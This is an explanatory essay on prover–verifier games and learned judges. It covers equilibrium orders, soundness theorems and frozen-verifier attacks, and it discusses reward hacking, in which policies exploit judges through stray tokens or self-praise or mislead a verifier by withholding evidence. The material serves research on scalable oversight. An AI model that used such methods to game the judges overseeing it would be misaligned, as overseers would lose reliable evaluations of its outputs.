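# Prover–verifier games and the soundness of learned judges

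## What a prover–verifier game is and why it bears on value judges

A prover–verifier game trains two models against each other. The prover is strong but untrusted, and is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its claims, true or not. The verifier, which is weaker but trusted, is rewarded for accepting only true claims. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named the idea and gave a first analysis of it in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, inspired by work on interactive proofs in theoretical computer science that dates back to the 1980s. The hope is that the two models settle on a form of evidence the verifier can check for itself, so that people can benefit from the prover's strength without having to trust it.

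### When a score stops tracking quality

Developers of language models already run something close to a prover–verifier game, mostly without calling it one. When a task has no rule for marking answers, they train one model, the policy, to produce answers that a second model, the judge, scores highly. The judge may be a reward model, which outputs a single number and usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, or a language model that grades answers against written criteria or a reference solution. Either way, the score is a proxy for something else that people care about, and may not match it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

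High accuracy on ordinary test answers gives a judge little protection against exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that mark mathematics answers. One had a static accuracy of 0.979 but accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems. In all three of their training runs against that judge on hard problems, the policy came to exploit it. However, they had planted the bad answers in the policy beforehand, and control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about what happens after a policy finds a flaw than about how often policies find one.

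Those judges mark mathematics. A value judge is a learned model that scores something more awkward, which is how far people would approve of an answer after good reflection. The reflection matters because a tired rater with thirty seconds to spare may well approve of flattery. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes machines that choose whichever action a person would rate highest, where the person may hypothetically use powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and very long periods of time before rating. Nobody can run that procedure, so a value judge has to learn from ratings made with less time and help, and generalise. It is also unclear whether the procedure would return a single verdict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith worries about circularity and indeterminacy in any standard of this type.

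Over-optimisation means training a policy on a judge's score until the score rises while true quality falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still uses the term in that sense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model play the part of people. Its verdicts counted as the truth, and smaller reward models learned from them and served as judges. The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to draw $n$ answers and keep the one it scores highest, and for this method they found that true quality follows a parabola:

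$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $R$ is true quality relative to the starting policy, and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from that policy's usual output. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, while the judge's own score keeps rising.

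Random error can't fully explain the fall in true quality, even though heavy selection favors answers with lucky scores. Gao and colleagues show that if the judge's error is independent noise that is either bell-shaped or tightly bounded, and true quality is also bell-shaped, then selecting for high scores still raises true quality, though by less than the scores rise. For true quality to fall, either the noise must have a less well-behaved distribution or the judge must err systematically, in a direction that the policy can move in.

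In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) model the score from a judge with systematic errors as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. They define reward hacking as occurring when the expected bias term grows during training and expected true quality does not. To make this visible, they deliberately added a bonus for answers that contain self-praise. A small language model trained on health questions with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, down from 42.8 before training. Training with the same judge without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

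Outside such constructed cases, nobody has a measure of true quality to compare with the judge's scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking as the gap that opens during training between the judge's scores and those of a stronger judge, whose scores aren't ground truth either. Developers would prefer a judge that no policy can push into approving a bad answer, and computer science has a precise version of that requirement.

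### Interactive proofs

Suppose someone claims that a traveller can make a round trip through forty towns on the existing bus lines, passing through each town exactly once. Finding such a tour may take an enormous search, but a person with a map can check a proposed list in a few minutes by confirming that it includes every town once and that a bus runs between each town and the next. If no such tour exists, no list will pass, however clever its author, so the checker doesn't have to judge whether the author is honest.

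Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, extended this setup. Their prover has unlimited computing power, while their verifier must finish in polynomial time, which means roughly that its work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the claim. The verifier may toss coins and question the prover, and it may be wrong with very small probability.

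One of their examples shows how the verifier's questions help. The prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as $y$ when divided by $x$. The verifier secretly tosses $n$ coins. For each coin, it picks a new random number $z$ that shares no factor with $x$, and sends the prover $z^2$ modulo $x$ for heads or $z^2 y$ modulo $x$ for tails. The prover must then say how every coin landed. If the claim is true, $z^2$ is a square and $z^2 y$ is not, so a powerful enough prover gets them all right. If the claim is false, both are random squares with the same distribution, so the prover can only guess. It gets every coin right with probability $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in a million for twenty coins.

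Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the general definitions in a form that suits learned models. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $S$ the subset for which the claim is true. A prover $p$ and a verifier $v$ form a valid proof system if, for error bounds $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ with $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, they satisfy two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if $x$ is in $S$, then $v$, after exchanging messages with $p$, accepts with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$.
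- *Soundness*: if $x$ is not in $S$, then $v$ rejects with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_s$, after exchanging messages with *any* prover $p'$.

The condition on the sum excludes verifiers that ignore their input. A verifier that accepts with a fixed probability $q$ wrongly rejects true claims with probability $1 - q$ and wrongly accepts false ones with probability $q$, so its error probabilities add up to exactly 1.

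Completeness requires only that one helpful prover exist, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one built with full knowledge of how the verifier works, and for every false claim, however rare. A test-set figure like 0.979 is therefore weak evidence of soundness. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that in the original setting the verifier need not trust the prover or know its program; it has to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

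Soundness against "any" prover depends on which provers are included. The original theory includes all machines. Hammond and Adam-Day restrict provers and verifiers to specified sets of strategies. With neural networks, the set of provers might be every setting of the weights in one architecture. A verifier that is sound against all of these networks may still accept a false claim from a larger one.

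### Who commits first

In the classical theory, people design the verifier's protocol and prove it correct. A learned verifier has no such proof behind it. It has a training process, and so one has to ask where the training ends up, which is where game theory comes in. Anil and colleagues give each player a loss, a number that its training pushes down. On an input $x$ with right answer $y$ (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), the prover sends a message $z$ and the verifier assigns a probability $p_v$ to each answer:

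$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)] \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)]$$

The verifier's loss falls as it puts more probability on the right answer, and the prover's loss falls as the verifier puts more probability on "yes". Their goals therefore conflict only when the claim is false.

A player's best response is the strategy that does best for it, given what the other player does. At a Nash equilibrium each strategy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This is the standard solution concept for games in which both players choose at once. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits first, and chooses its strategy in the knowledge that the other player, the follower, will see it and give a best response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*,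 write the leader's problem as

$$\min_{x_1} \Big\{ f_1(x_1, x_2) \;\Big|\; x_2 \in \arg\min_{y} f_2(x_1, y) \Big\}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the losses of leader and follower, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ their strategies. At a Nash equilibrium the leader's search would hold $x_2$ still. Here $x_2$ shifts every time $x_1$ does. If the follower has several equally good replies, the formal definition makes the leader reckon with the one that hurts it most, which is the reading one wants for a safety argument.

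A small game from a University of Illinois lecture shows how much the order can matter. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second, and here higher is better.

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Alice plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, Up is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob can work that out, so he plays Left, and each gets 1. If Alice can commit to Down and let Bob see it, his best reply is Right and she gets 2. Down would be a mistake in the simultaneous game, and committing to it helps her only because it changes Bob's reply.

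A neural network's strategy is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Committing first therefore means fixing the weights while the other player keeps training. In a verifier-leading game, the verifier's weights are fixed, and the prover then trains against them for any length of time. "First" refers to the order in which the players fix their weights, not the order in which they send messages. In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover always sends its message before the verifier gives its verdict, whichever player leads.

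Choosing weights with the follower's reply in view is harder than ordinary training. Fiez and colleagues give the leader a gradient with an extra term. If $r(x_1)$ is the follower's best response, the leader follows

$$Df_1 = D_1 f_1 + D_2 f_1 \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_1}$$

The term $D_1 f_1$ is the direct effect of changing the leader's own weights, and the rest is the indirect effect through the follower's changed reply. The leader also learns much more slowly than the follower, so at each step the follower has had time to get close to its best response.

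Common practice with learned judges matches this only in part. Developers train a judge, freeze it and then train a policy on its scores, so the judge does move first. But they train it to make the average error small on answers that people or earlier policies wrote, not on the answers a policy will produce after a long search for high scores. The judge therefore moves first without having solved the leader's problem, and over-optimisation is roughly what one would expect. This matters because Anil and colleagues prove, under assumptions that need a close look, that a verifier which does solve the leader's problem is sound.

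### The judge as verifier

The policy is the prover, the judge is the verifier, and the claim being checked is "this answer deserves approval". The claim is false if people would reject the answer after careful reflection. Training rewards the policy for getting approval, whether or not the answer deserves it, and this incentive can shape the policy even if it has no intention to deceive. Completeness means that a good answer can get a good score. Soundness means that no policy in the class considered can get a good score for a bad answer. A judge gives a graded score while a verifier accepts or rejects, but setting a threshold on the score turns it into an accept-or-reject decision.

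Other differences are harder to remove. Hammond and Adam-Day's running example is a powerful system that writes code and a weaker one that decides whether the code meets its specification. Their verifier learns from a sample of correctly labelled cases, and for code it is at least clear what a correct label would be. For a value judge, the correct label is the verdict of the imaginary, well-resourced rater, which no one can look up. The bus tour was also easy to check because the evidence is short and the verifier can inspect every step. Nobody has shown whether "this is good advice for someone deciding how to care for a dying parent" has evidence of that kind.

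With those reservations, the question about learned judges is at which equilibria a judge is sound, and against which policies. Which equilibrium applies depends on whether the judge or the policy fixes its weights first, and training may not reach it. The policies also need to be specified, because a judge might be sound against every policy it was trained with but fail against a later one that is larger or trained for longer.

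## Which order of play makes the verifier sound

Anil and colleagues answer this for a deliberately bare version of the game, in which the prover sends a single message and there is no second round. Write $f(x)$ for the right answer to input $x$ (still 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), $p$ for the prover's strategy and $v$ for the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". The prover argues for "yes" on every input, so the two log losses become

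$$\mathcal{L}_v = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\log v + (1-f(x))\log(1-v)\big] \qquad \mathcal{L}_p = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log v]$$

On a false claim, the prover's loss grows without limit as $v$ approaches 0. With base-2 logarithms, losses are measured in bits. An answer of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, certainty in the right answer gives no loss, and certainty in the wrong answer gives an infinite loss, which causes problems later. Anil and colleagues allow other convex losses but prefer the logarithm because its gradient fades only as a player gets the verdict it is trained to get.

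They restate completeness and soundness in terms of recall and precision, which are more familiar in machine learning. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Completeness means that some prover can give the verifier perfect recall, and soundness means that no prover can make its precision less than perfect.

The verifier has a stock of yes-or-no rules and mixes them, so that weight 0.3 on a rule that accepts and 0.7 on one that rejects gives an output of 0.3. The whole analysis assumes that the stock already contains a rule $v^*$ with these two properties:

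$$\exists p\;\forall x:\; v^*(x,p(x)) = f(x) \qquad\qquad \forall p\;\forall x:\; v^*(x,p(x)) = 1 \Rightarrow f(x)=1$$

The left-hand condition is completeness and the right-hand one is soundness. The realisability assumption is that a sound verifier exists, so the theory only addresses whether the game leads to it.

### Eight orders of play

The players may choose their strategies simultaneously or one after the other, and the problem instance (a particular input with its right answer) may appear before, between or after their choices. Anil and colleagues consider all eight combinations. In the table, a "good protocol" is a prover and verifier that together are complete and sound.

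| What comes first, second, third | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once, then the instance | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover, and neither can fix this alone |
| The instance, then both players at once | No | No | The verifier only has to know one answer |
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
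| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier only has to know one answer |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | The verifier only has to know one answer |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier only has to know one answer |

Proposition 1 of Anil and colleagues rules out half of the cases in the table. If the verifier sees the instance before choosing its strategy, it can choose the constant rule that returns the right answer to that instance. This "trivial verifier", as they call it, has zero loss but has learned nothing about checking. Similarly, a teacher who sees one exam script and its official grade before writing the marking scheme could write "award a B" and be perfectly accurate.

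Their proposition that equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good protocol is worded a little too strongly, because the trivial verifier shows only that it isn't sufficient. A good protocol also gives the verifier zero loss on a known instance, and the prover can't improve on it either, so by their argument for simultaneous play it ought to remain an equilibrium, among many useless ones. The practical conclusion doesn't change, since training that can stop at any equilibrium won't necessarily stop at a useful one.

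That leaves four orders, in which the verifier chooses without knowing which claim it will face. They differ only in where the prover comes.

### A game with three tokens

Anil and colleagues prove one of their theorems with an example small enough to work by hand, and the same example can be used for their other theorems. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer equals the input, so the claim is true exactly when the input is 1. The prover can send token 0, 1 or 2. It has two strategies, an honest one that sends the input and a silent one that always sends 2. The verifier sees only the token and mixes three rules. The checking rule accepts token 1 and rejects the others, the second rule always says "no", and the third always says "yes".

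Token 1 works as evidence here because neither strategy sends it on input 0. But the example breaks one of the paper's general conditions, namely that the prover can also use every constant strategy. A prover that always sent 1 would fool the checking rule. Accepting only when the token and the input are both 1 would fix this, but as written, the game's soundness comes from a limit on what the prover can send.

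If the prover is honest and the verifier uses the checking rule, the verifier is always right and its loss is 0. The prover's loss is infinite, because the claim is false half the time and the verifier then gives "yes" a probability of exactly zero.

If the prover is silent, token 2 carries no information, so the verifier's best strategy is to say 50% every time, by putting half its weight on "always yes" and half on "always no". Both players then lose exactly 1 bit.

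### When the prover leads

A prover that commits first chooses silence, which loses it 1 bit, because if it committed to honesty the verifier would learn to read the tokens and the prover's loss would be infinite. The silent pair is therefore an equilibrium, although it is neither complete nor sound, and the honest pair is not an equilibrium. This proves Theorem 1, that a prover-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good protocol. Anil and colleagues call the failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of putting out so much material that people give up on working out what is true.

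One example is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) addresses that question by studying a sender who commits to a way of releasing information and a receiver who knows how the sender chose it and draws the correct inference. It shows that releasing nothing is optimal for the sender whenever the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief.

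The log loss satisfies that condition. Suppose the verifier learns about a claim only from the message. It minimises its loss by reporting $q$, the probability that the claim is true given that message. The prover's expected loss is then the average of $-\log q$ over its messages. Whatever the prover does, the average of $q$ equals the overall share of true claims, because correct inference is unbiased on average. Since $-\log q$ is convex, spreading $q$ out around that average can only raise the prover's expected loss. If half of all claims are true, and the messages move the verifier to 90% half of the time and to 10% the other half, the prover's expected loss is about 1.74 bits, against 1 bit for silence, because its loss rises more when $q$ drops to 10% than it falls when $q$ rises to 90%.

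The result depends on the verifier giving graded probabilities. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's best-known example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who, the judge initially believes, is guilty with probability 30%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report the findings honestly. An uninformative investigation produces no convictions, and a fully informative one produces a conviction rate of 30%. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which leaves the judge indifferent. The judge convicts when indifferent, so the conviction rate is 60%.

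If a learned verifier with a 50% threshold replaces the judge and is trained to convergence against a fixed prover, the prover's best commitment changes from silence to mixing in as many false claims as the verifier will accept. Half of what the verifier accepts is then false. This is arguably worse than flooding the zone, because a verifier that always answers 50% is visibly useless, whereas this one has perfect recall and makes the best decisions it can with the information it gets, yet its precision is only 50%.

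Neither result rules out letting a prover lead. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover called Alice commits first and her opponent, Bob, replies. Under the game's payoffs, an Alice who always answers correctly beats any Bob, however much computing power he has, so committing to correct answers doesn't hurt her. Under the loss used by Anil and colleagues, a truthful leader incurs an infinite loss on false claims. The problem comes from combining that loss with a prover that moves first.

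### When both choose at once

In simultaneous play, a good protocol is always a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3). The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't gain by changing its strategy. The prover can't gain either, because it already convinces the verifier of every true claim, and soundness means that no other strategy would convince the verifier of a false one.

The converse fails, as the silent pair shows. If the verifier answers 50% to every token, an honest prover loses 1 bit, the same as a silent one, so the prover has no reason to start being honest. A verifier that switched entirely to the checking rule while the prover stayed silent would reject every true claim with certainty and incur an infinite loss. Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so the silent pair is a Nash equilibrium. A good protocol needs one player to send evidence and the other to read it, but neither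 gains by starting alone. Anil and colleagues call this the "coordination problem."

They still count simultaneous play among the three usable formulations because its equilibria include good protocols. But equilibrium is necessary for a good protocol, not sufficient, so the verifier may still be unsound when neither model can improve further.

In the three-token game, at least, the bad equilibrium with a silent prover is precarious, though Anil and colleagues do not work this out. A silent prover never sends token 1, so the verifier can move its "no" weight from "always no" to the checking rule without increasing its loss. It still answers 50% to token 2, but now it accepts token 1 with certainty. An honest prover would then lose 1 bit on input 0 and nothing on input 1, an average of half a bit, while a silent one would still lose 1 bit. The prover therefore does better by being honest.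 This fits with Anil and colleagues' finding that ordinary gradient descent, with both players learning at once, reaches the good protocol in a closely related game.

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) found much the same structure in an economic setting, where the informed party can hide evidence but can't forge it. In one of their examples, a dean sets a professor's salary after seeing whatever evidence the professor chooses to show. In one equilibrium, professors with good news show it and earn 90, while those who show nothing earn 50. In another, nobody shows anything, the dean ignores all evidence and everyone earns 60. The second equilibrium survives only because the dean believes that any professor who unexpectedly showed an acceptance letter would probably be hiding a rejection as well.

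Their remedy is to add two small assumptions. An agent who would earn the same either way prefers to tell the whole truth, and every agent has some tiny probability of telling the whole truth in any case. Under these assumptions the uninformative equilibrium disappears, and any equilibrium that remains gives both sides exactly the payoffs they would get if the dean had committed to a salary policy in advance. Hart and colleagues recount that Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier shown a weaker result for accept-or-reject decisions, in which the best outcome with commitment is also an equilibrium outcome without it, but other equilibria may exist.

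That weaker statement is close to what Anil and colleagues prove for learned verifiers. Whether training tends towards the truth is an empirical question. It would if the prover started out sending informative messages, before learning to do otherwise, but not if the prover started out silent and the verifier had already learned to ignore it.

### When the verifier leads

If the verifier commits first and the instance appears afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols (Theorem 2). One direction of the proof repeats the argument for simultaneous play. The other direction assumes that the verifier has committed to a protocol that is not complete and sound, and considers the play that follows.

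If the verifier is incomplete, no prover can convince it of some true claim, so it has a positive loss on that claim. If it is unsound, some message makes it accept a false claim. The prover replies after the verifier has committed and sends that message, so the verifier again has a positive loss. The verifier could have had zero loss by choosing $v^*$, because the prover would have replied with valid proofs of the true claims. A verifier that anticipates the prover's replies would therefore choose $v^*$, so an incomplete or unsound verifier cannot be part of an equilibrium.

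Simultaneous play lacks the last step. At the silent equilibrium, a verifier considering the checking rule must assume that the prover will stay silent, so switching looks disastrous. A verifier that moves first can count on the prover to respond. The argument holds only if every claim has some chance of coming up. The verifier's loss is an average over claims, so a claim that never comes up adds nothing to it, even if a prover could easily get that claim accepted.

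The two successful orders correspond to different kinds of attack on a frozen verifier. In the order verifier, prover, instance, an attacker trains a prover against the verifier and then runs it on new claims. In the order verifier, instance, prover, the attacker searches for a message that gets one particular claim accepted. Sampling many answers to a single question and keeping the one the verifier scores highest is a mild version of the second attack.

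By Corollary 1, every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. This is not true of games in general. In the Illinois lecture's game, Alice would rather switch back to Up once Bob's reply is fixed. A complete and sound verifier cannot gain by deviating, because its loss is already at its minimum. The corollary is useful in practice because training a true leader takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues instead train both players at once, then freeze the verifier and test whether the players have reached one of the good equilibria.

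Later papers extend the theorem to games with more players. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves the equivalence for a game with a helpful prover, which is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions, and a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for convincing it of incorrect ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the model that solves the problem from the models that present the solution to the verifier, and drops the assumption that the solution is correct at equilibrium. When the solution is wrong, both presenters have the role of tricking the verifier, and the paper's proof has to handle that case separately.

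### What happens when the prover is indifferent

Putting numbers into the three-token game reveals a weak point in Theorem 2. The calculations here follow from Anil and colleagues' definitions but are not in their paper.

When the verifier leads, it can commit to the checking rule, which is complete and sound. On input 0, this rule gives "yes" a probability of exactly zero whichever token the prover sends, so the prover's average loss is infinite whether it is honest or silent. The prover therefore has no reason to prefer the honest reply that the theorem predicts over silence. If it is silent, the verifier rejects every true claim with certainty, and the verifier's loss is infinite too.

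A slightly uncertain verifier doesn't have this problem. For example, it can answer 0.99 to token 1 and 0.01 to the other tokens by putting weight 0.98 on the checking rule and 0.01 on each of the constant rules.

| Verifier's answer to token 1, and to other tokens | Prover's loss if honest | Prover's loss if silent | Verifier's loss if prover is honest | Verifier's loss if prover is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
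| 1 and 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 3.33 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the prover loses about 3.33 bits if it is honest and about 6.64 if it is silent, so it is honest, and the verifier loses only about 0.01 bits. The prover would much prefer the bottom row. It could reach that row by moving first, as in the flood-the-zone result, but a prover that moves second cannot change the strategy the verifier has already chosen.

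So the outcome in the top row depends on the tie-breaking rule. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, describe the two standard conventions. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium resolves the follower's ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one resolves them against the leader. Hammond and Adam-Day use the weak, or pessimistic, convention, as do Fiez and colleagues. Anil and colleagues avoid the choice by assuming, "for simplicity", that equilibria are unique, but in their example the prover's best reply to the checking rule is not unique.

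With pessimistic ties, the honest pair is not a verifier-leading equilibrium, because the verifier has no best commitment. Its loss approaches zero as its answers approach 0 and 1, but jumps to infinity if they reach those values.

Optimistic ties make the honest pair an equilibrium, but they also allow equilibria in which the verifier is unsound. Suppose A and B are false claims, and the verifier rejects every argument for A but accepts one bad argument for B. Rejecting A with certainty already makes the prover's average loss infinite, so using the bad argument for B can't lower it. If ties go the verifier's way, the prover never uses that argument, the verifier's loss is zero, and the pair counts as an equilibrium even though the verifier is unsound. The theorem therefore fails in one direction under each tie-breaking convention if it is read strictly, with the prover choosing before it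 sees the claim.

These problems disappear if the prover chooses after seeing the claim, because it then compares its options on that claim alone. It strictly prefers to prove a true claim and strictly prefers to use the bad argument for B, so the theorem holds for the order verifier, instance, prover. Keeping the verifier's answers away from 0 and 1 also works. Anil and colleagues do this in their analysis of gradient descent by adding label smoothing, a standard technique that penalises extreme confidence, to avoid degenerate cases.

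Bulinski and colleagues give some reason to expect a fix like this. They cite a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that in almost all finite games, a leader can get arbitrarily close to its optimistic payoff by adjusting its commitment slightly, even when ties go against it. The theorem doesn't cover the prover–verifier game, which has infinite losses, but the same adjustment works. They also warn that a commitment very close to an unstable one leaves the leader exposed to a follower that is slightly careless about its own payoff. This is less of a problem in the three-token game, because the prover's advantage from honesty grows as the verifier approaches certainty, from 3.3 bits when the verifier answers 0.99 and 0.01 to about 5 bits at 0.999 and 0.001. The advantage vanishes only when the verifier is completely certain.

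In the top row, the checking rule stays sound whatever the prover does, because soundness is a property of the verifier alone. An indifferent prover threatens only completeness in practice, since it may not send the proof that the verifier would have accepted.

### What realisability assumes

The larger reservation is that the theorem requires $v^*$ to be deterministic, to accept no false claim from any prover in the class considered, and to accept every true claim from one particular prover in that class. Later versions of the theorem rely on the same assumption. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* starts its proof from the fact that a perfect classifier would have no loss, and infers that a leading verifier will choose one that is equally good.

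The assumption is harmless for some problems. A rule that checks a proposed bus tour stop by stop is deterministic and never wrong, and a prover with enough computing power can find the tour if there is one. Hammond and Adam-Day show that if a set of claims has a proof system with no soundness error and a polynomial-time verifier, then the set belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every true claim has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The coin-tossing protocol for non-squares does not satisfy the assumption, because its verifier is random and has a small chance of accepting a false claim. Much of the power of interactive proofs is thought to come from tolerating such errors. Hammond and Adam-Day show by counterexample that the equivalence in Theorem 2 no longer holds once these errors are allowed.

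When no perfect rule is available, a leading verifier's best commitment can still trust forgeries. In the three-token example, suppose that for one false claim in twenty the prover can forge token 1, and the verifier can't tell the forgery from the real token. The prover sends token 1 whenever it can. The verifier's best commitment is to answer $1/1.05$, or about 95%, when it sees token 1, because almost all the claims that come with it are true. This gives an average loss of about 0.145 bits, the lowest any commitment can achieve, but the verifier also gives about 95% to every forgery.

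Going first lets a verifier make full use of the evidence the claims allow, but doesn't add any. A verifier whose loss has settled at 0.145 bits may have missed a sound rule that more training or a larger network would find, or it may already be the best verifier possible. The theorem assumes the first case, but nothing in the training run shows whether that assumption is correct.

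## Small networks trained together and tested against a frozen verifier

A good equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. Anil and colleagues proved how gradient descent behaves in a toy game, then trained small neural networks on that game and on a visual search task.

### Gradient descent on the erasure channel

The toy game extends the three-token game to tokens 0, 1, …, $K$. The prover can't send token 1 when the input is 0, or token 0 when the input is 1. This resembles a binary erasure channel, where a bit either arrives intact or goes missing, and tokens 2 to $K$ all stand for a missing bit. The prover can now choose among its allowed tokens with any probabilities, so training can change its strategy gradually.

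In the proofs, token 2 stands for all the silent tokens. The prover sends token 1 on a true claim with probability $a$, and token 0 on a false claim with probability $b$. Otherwise it sends token 2.

In Theorem 4, both players run gradient descent simultaneously. The prover ends up sending token 1 on every true claim, and the verifier accepts only token 1. In Theorem 5, the prover leads, which here means that its gradient takes the verifier's reply into account. The prover then ends up sending only silent tokens, whatever the input, so gradient descent reaches the flood-the-zone outcome too.

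Theorem 4 comes with conditions. The prover must start with some probability on every token open to it, and the verifier's loss must include label smoothing, with strength $\lambda > 0$. The theorem asks only for "reasonable learning rates", but its proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and so always sits at its best response. Its probabilities of "yes" for tokens 0, 1 and 2 are then

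$$q_0 = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda} \qquad q_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda} \qquad q_2 = \frac{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}{(2-a-b)(1+2\lambda)}$$

Without smoothing, $q_2$ would simply be the share of silent messages that come with true claims.

### Why one gradient changes sign

Up to a constant factor, the prover's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (2-a-b)\log\frac{1}{q_2} + a\log\frac{1}{q_1} + b\log\frac{1}{q_0}$$

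In simultaneous play, the prover differentiates this with the verifier's answers held fixed. A leading prover also counts how $q_2$ will shift when $a$ does. The two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{simultaneous}} = -\log(1+u) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{prover leads}} = -\log(1+u) + u$$

$$\text{with}\quad u = \frac{1-b}{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}$$

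For any positive $u$, $\log(1+u)$ is smaller than $u$, so the left gradient is negative and the right one is positive. Descent moves against the gradient, so $a$ rises to 1 in simultaneous play and falls to 0 when the prover leads.

A numerical example from these formulas, using natural logarithms, helps show why. Take $a = b = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. The verifier gives "yes" about 95% on token 1 and 50% on token 2. If those figures are fixed, the prover does better by sending token 1 on more of the true claims, and its gradient in $a$ is −0.65. But moving true claims from token 2 to token 1 makes silence (token 2) stronger evidence that a claim is false. The verifier therefore lowers $q_2$ and becomes less likely to accept the false claims sent with token 2. The term $u$ measures how much this hurts the prover. Here it is 0.91, which changes the gradient to +0.26.

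Only the gradient in $a$ changes sign when the prover leads, although Anil and colleagues describe the leading prover's gradients as "exactly the opposite" of the simultaneous ones. The gradient in $b$ is positive in both games (2.40 and 1.49 in the example), so neither prover learns to admit when a claim is false. In simultaneous play the verifier still learns to reject silence, because true claims no longer come with it.

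In the example, simultaneous descent leaves the prover with an average loss of about 2.26 bits, whereas permanent silence would have given it a loss of 1 bit. This happens even though every step looked like an improvement against the current verifier. The theorems therefore differ in the prover's foresight rather than its speed. The verifier responds almost instantly in both, and in the scheme of Fiez and colleagues the slower learner is the leader, so the prover of Theorem 4 already learns at a leader's pace and lacks only the extra term in its gradient. A prover that could predict how its messages would change the verifier's later training, and took the result into account, would have a reason to go silent. Ordinary gradient descent on a small network gives it no such foresight. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss a training method, Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness, that includes an estimate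 of the opponent's next update, and a prover trained that way would be influenced by at least part of $u$.

### Training for one equilibrium and checking for another

The theory favours a verifier that leads, yet Anil and colleagues trained for a Nash equilibrium. Their reason was mostly cost. As Hammond and Adam-Day explain, computing the extra term in a leading verifier's gradient involves inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of the prover's weights, and that is intractable for a large prover. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a cheaper search for the latter can still find one. Theorem 4 gave some hope that the search would end well. (Their summary table also credits verifier-leading descent with local convergence on the channel, but the convergence proofs cover only the other two cases.)

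The frozen-verifier test checks soundness by fixing the verifier's weights and giving the prover far more resources to fool it. The experimenter either continues training the prover or uses L-BFGS, a powerful optimiser, to adjust the prover's message for a particular input to maximise the verifier's score for "yes". These attacks correspond to the two orders of play in which a leading verifier should be sound. If either attack gets a false claim accepted, the verifier is unsound, and by Theorem 2 the pair was not at a verifier-leading equilibrium. Recall must also stay high, because a verifier that rejects everything would survive any attack.

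### Tells

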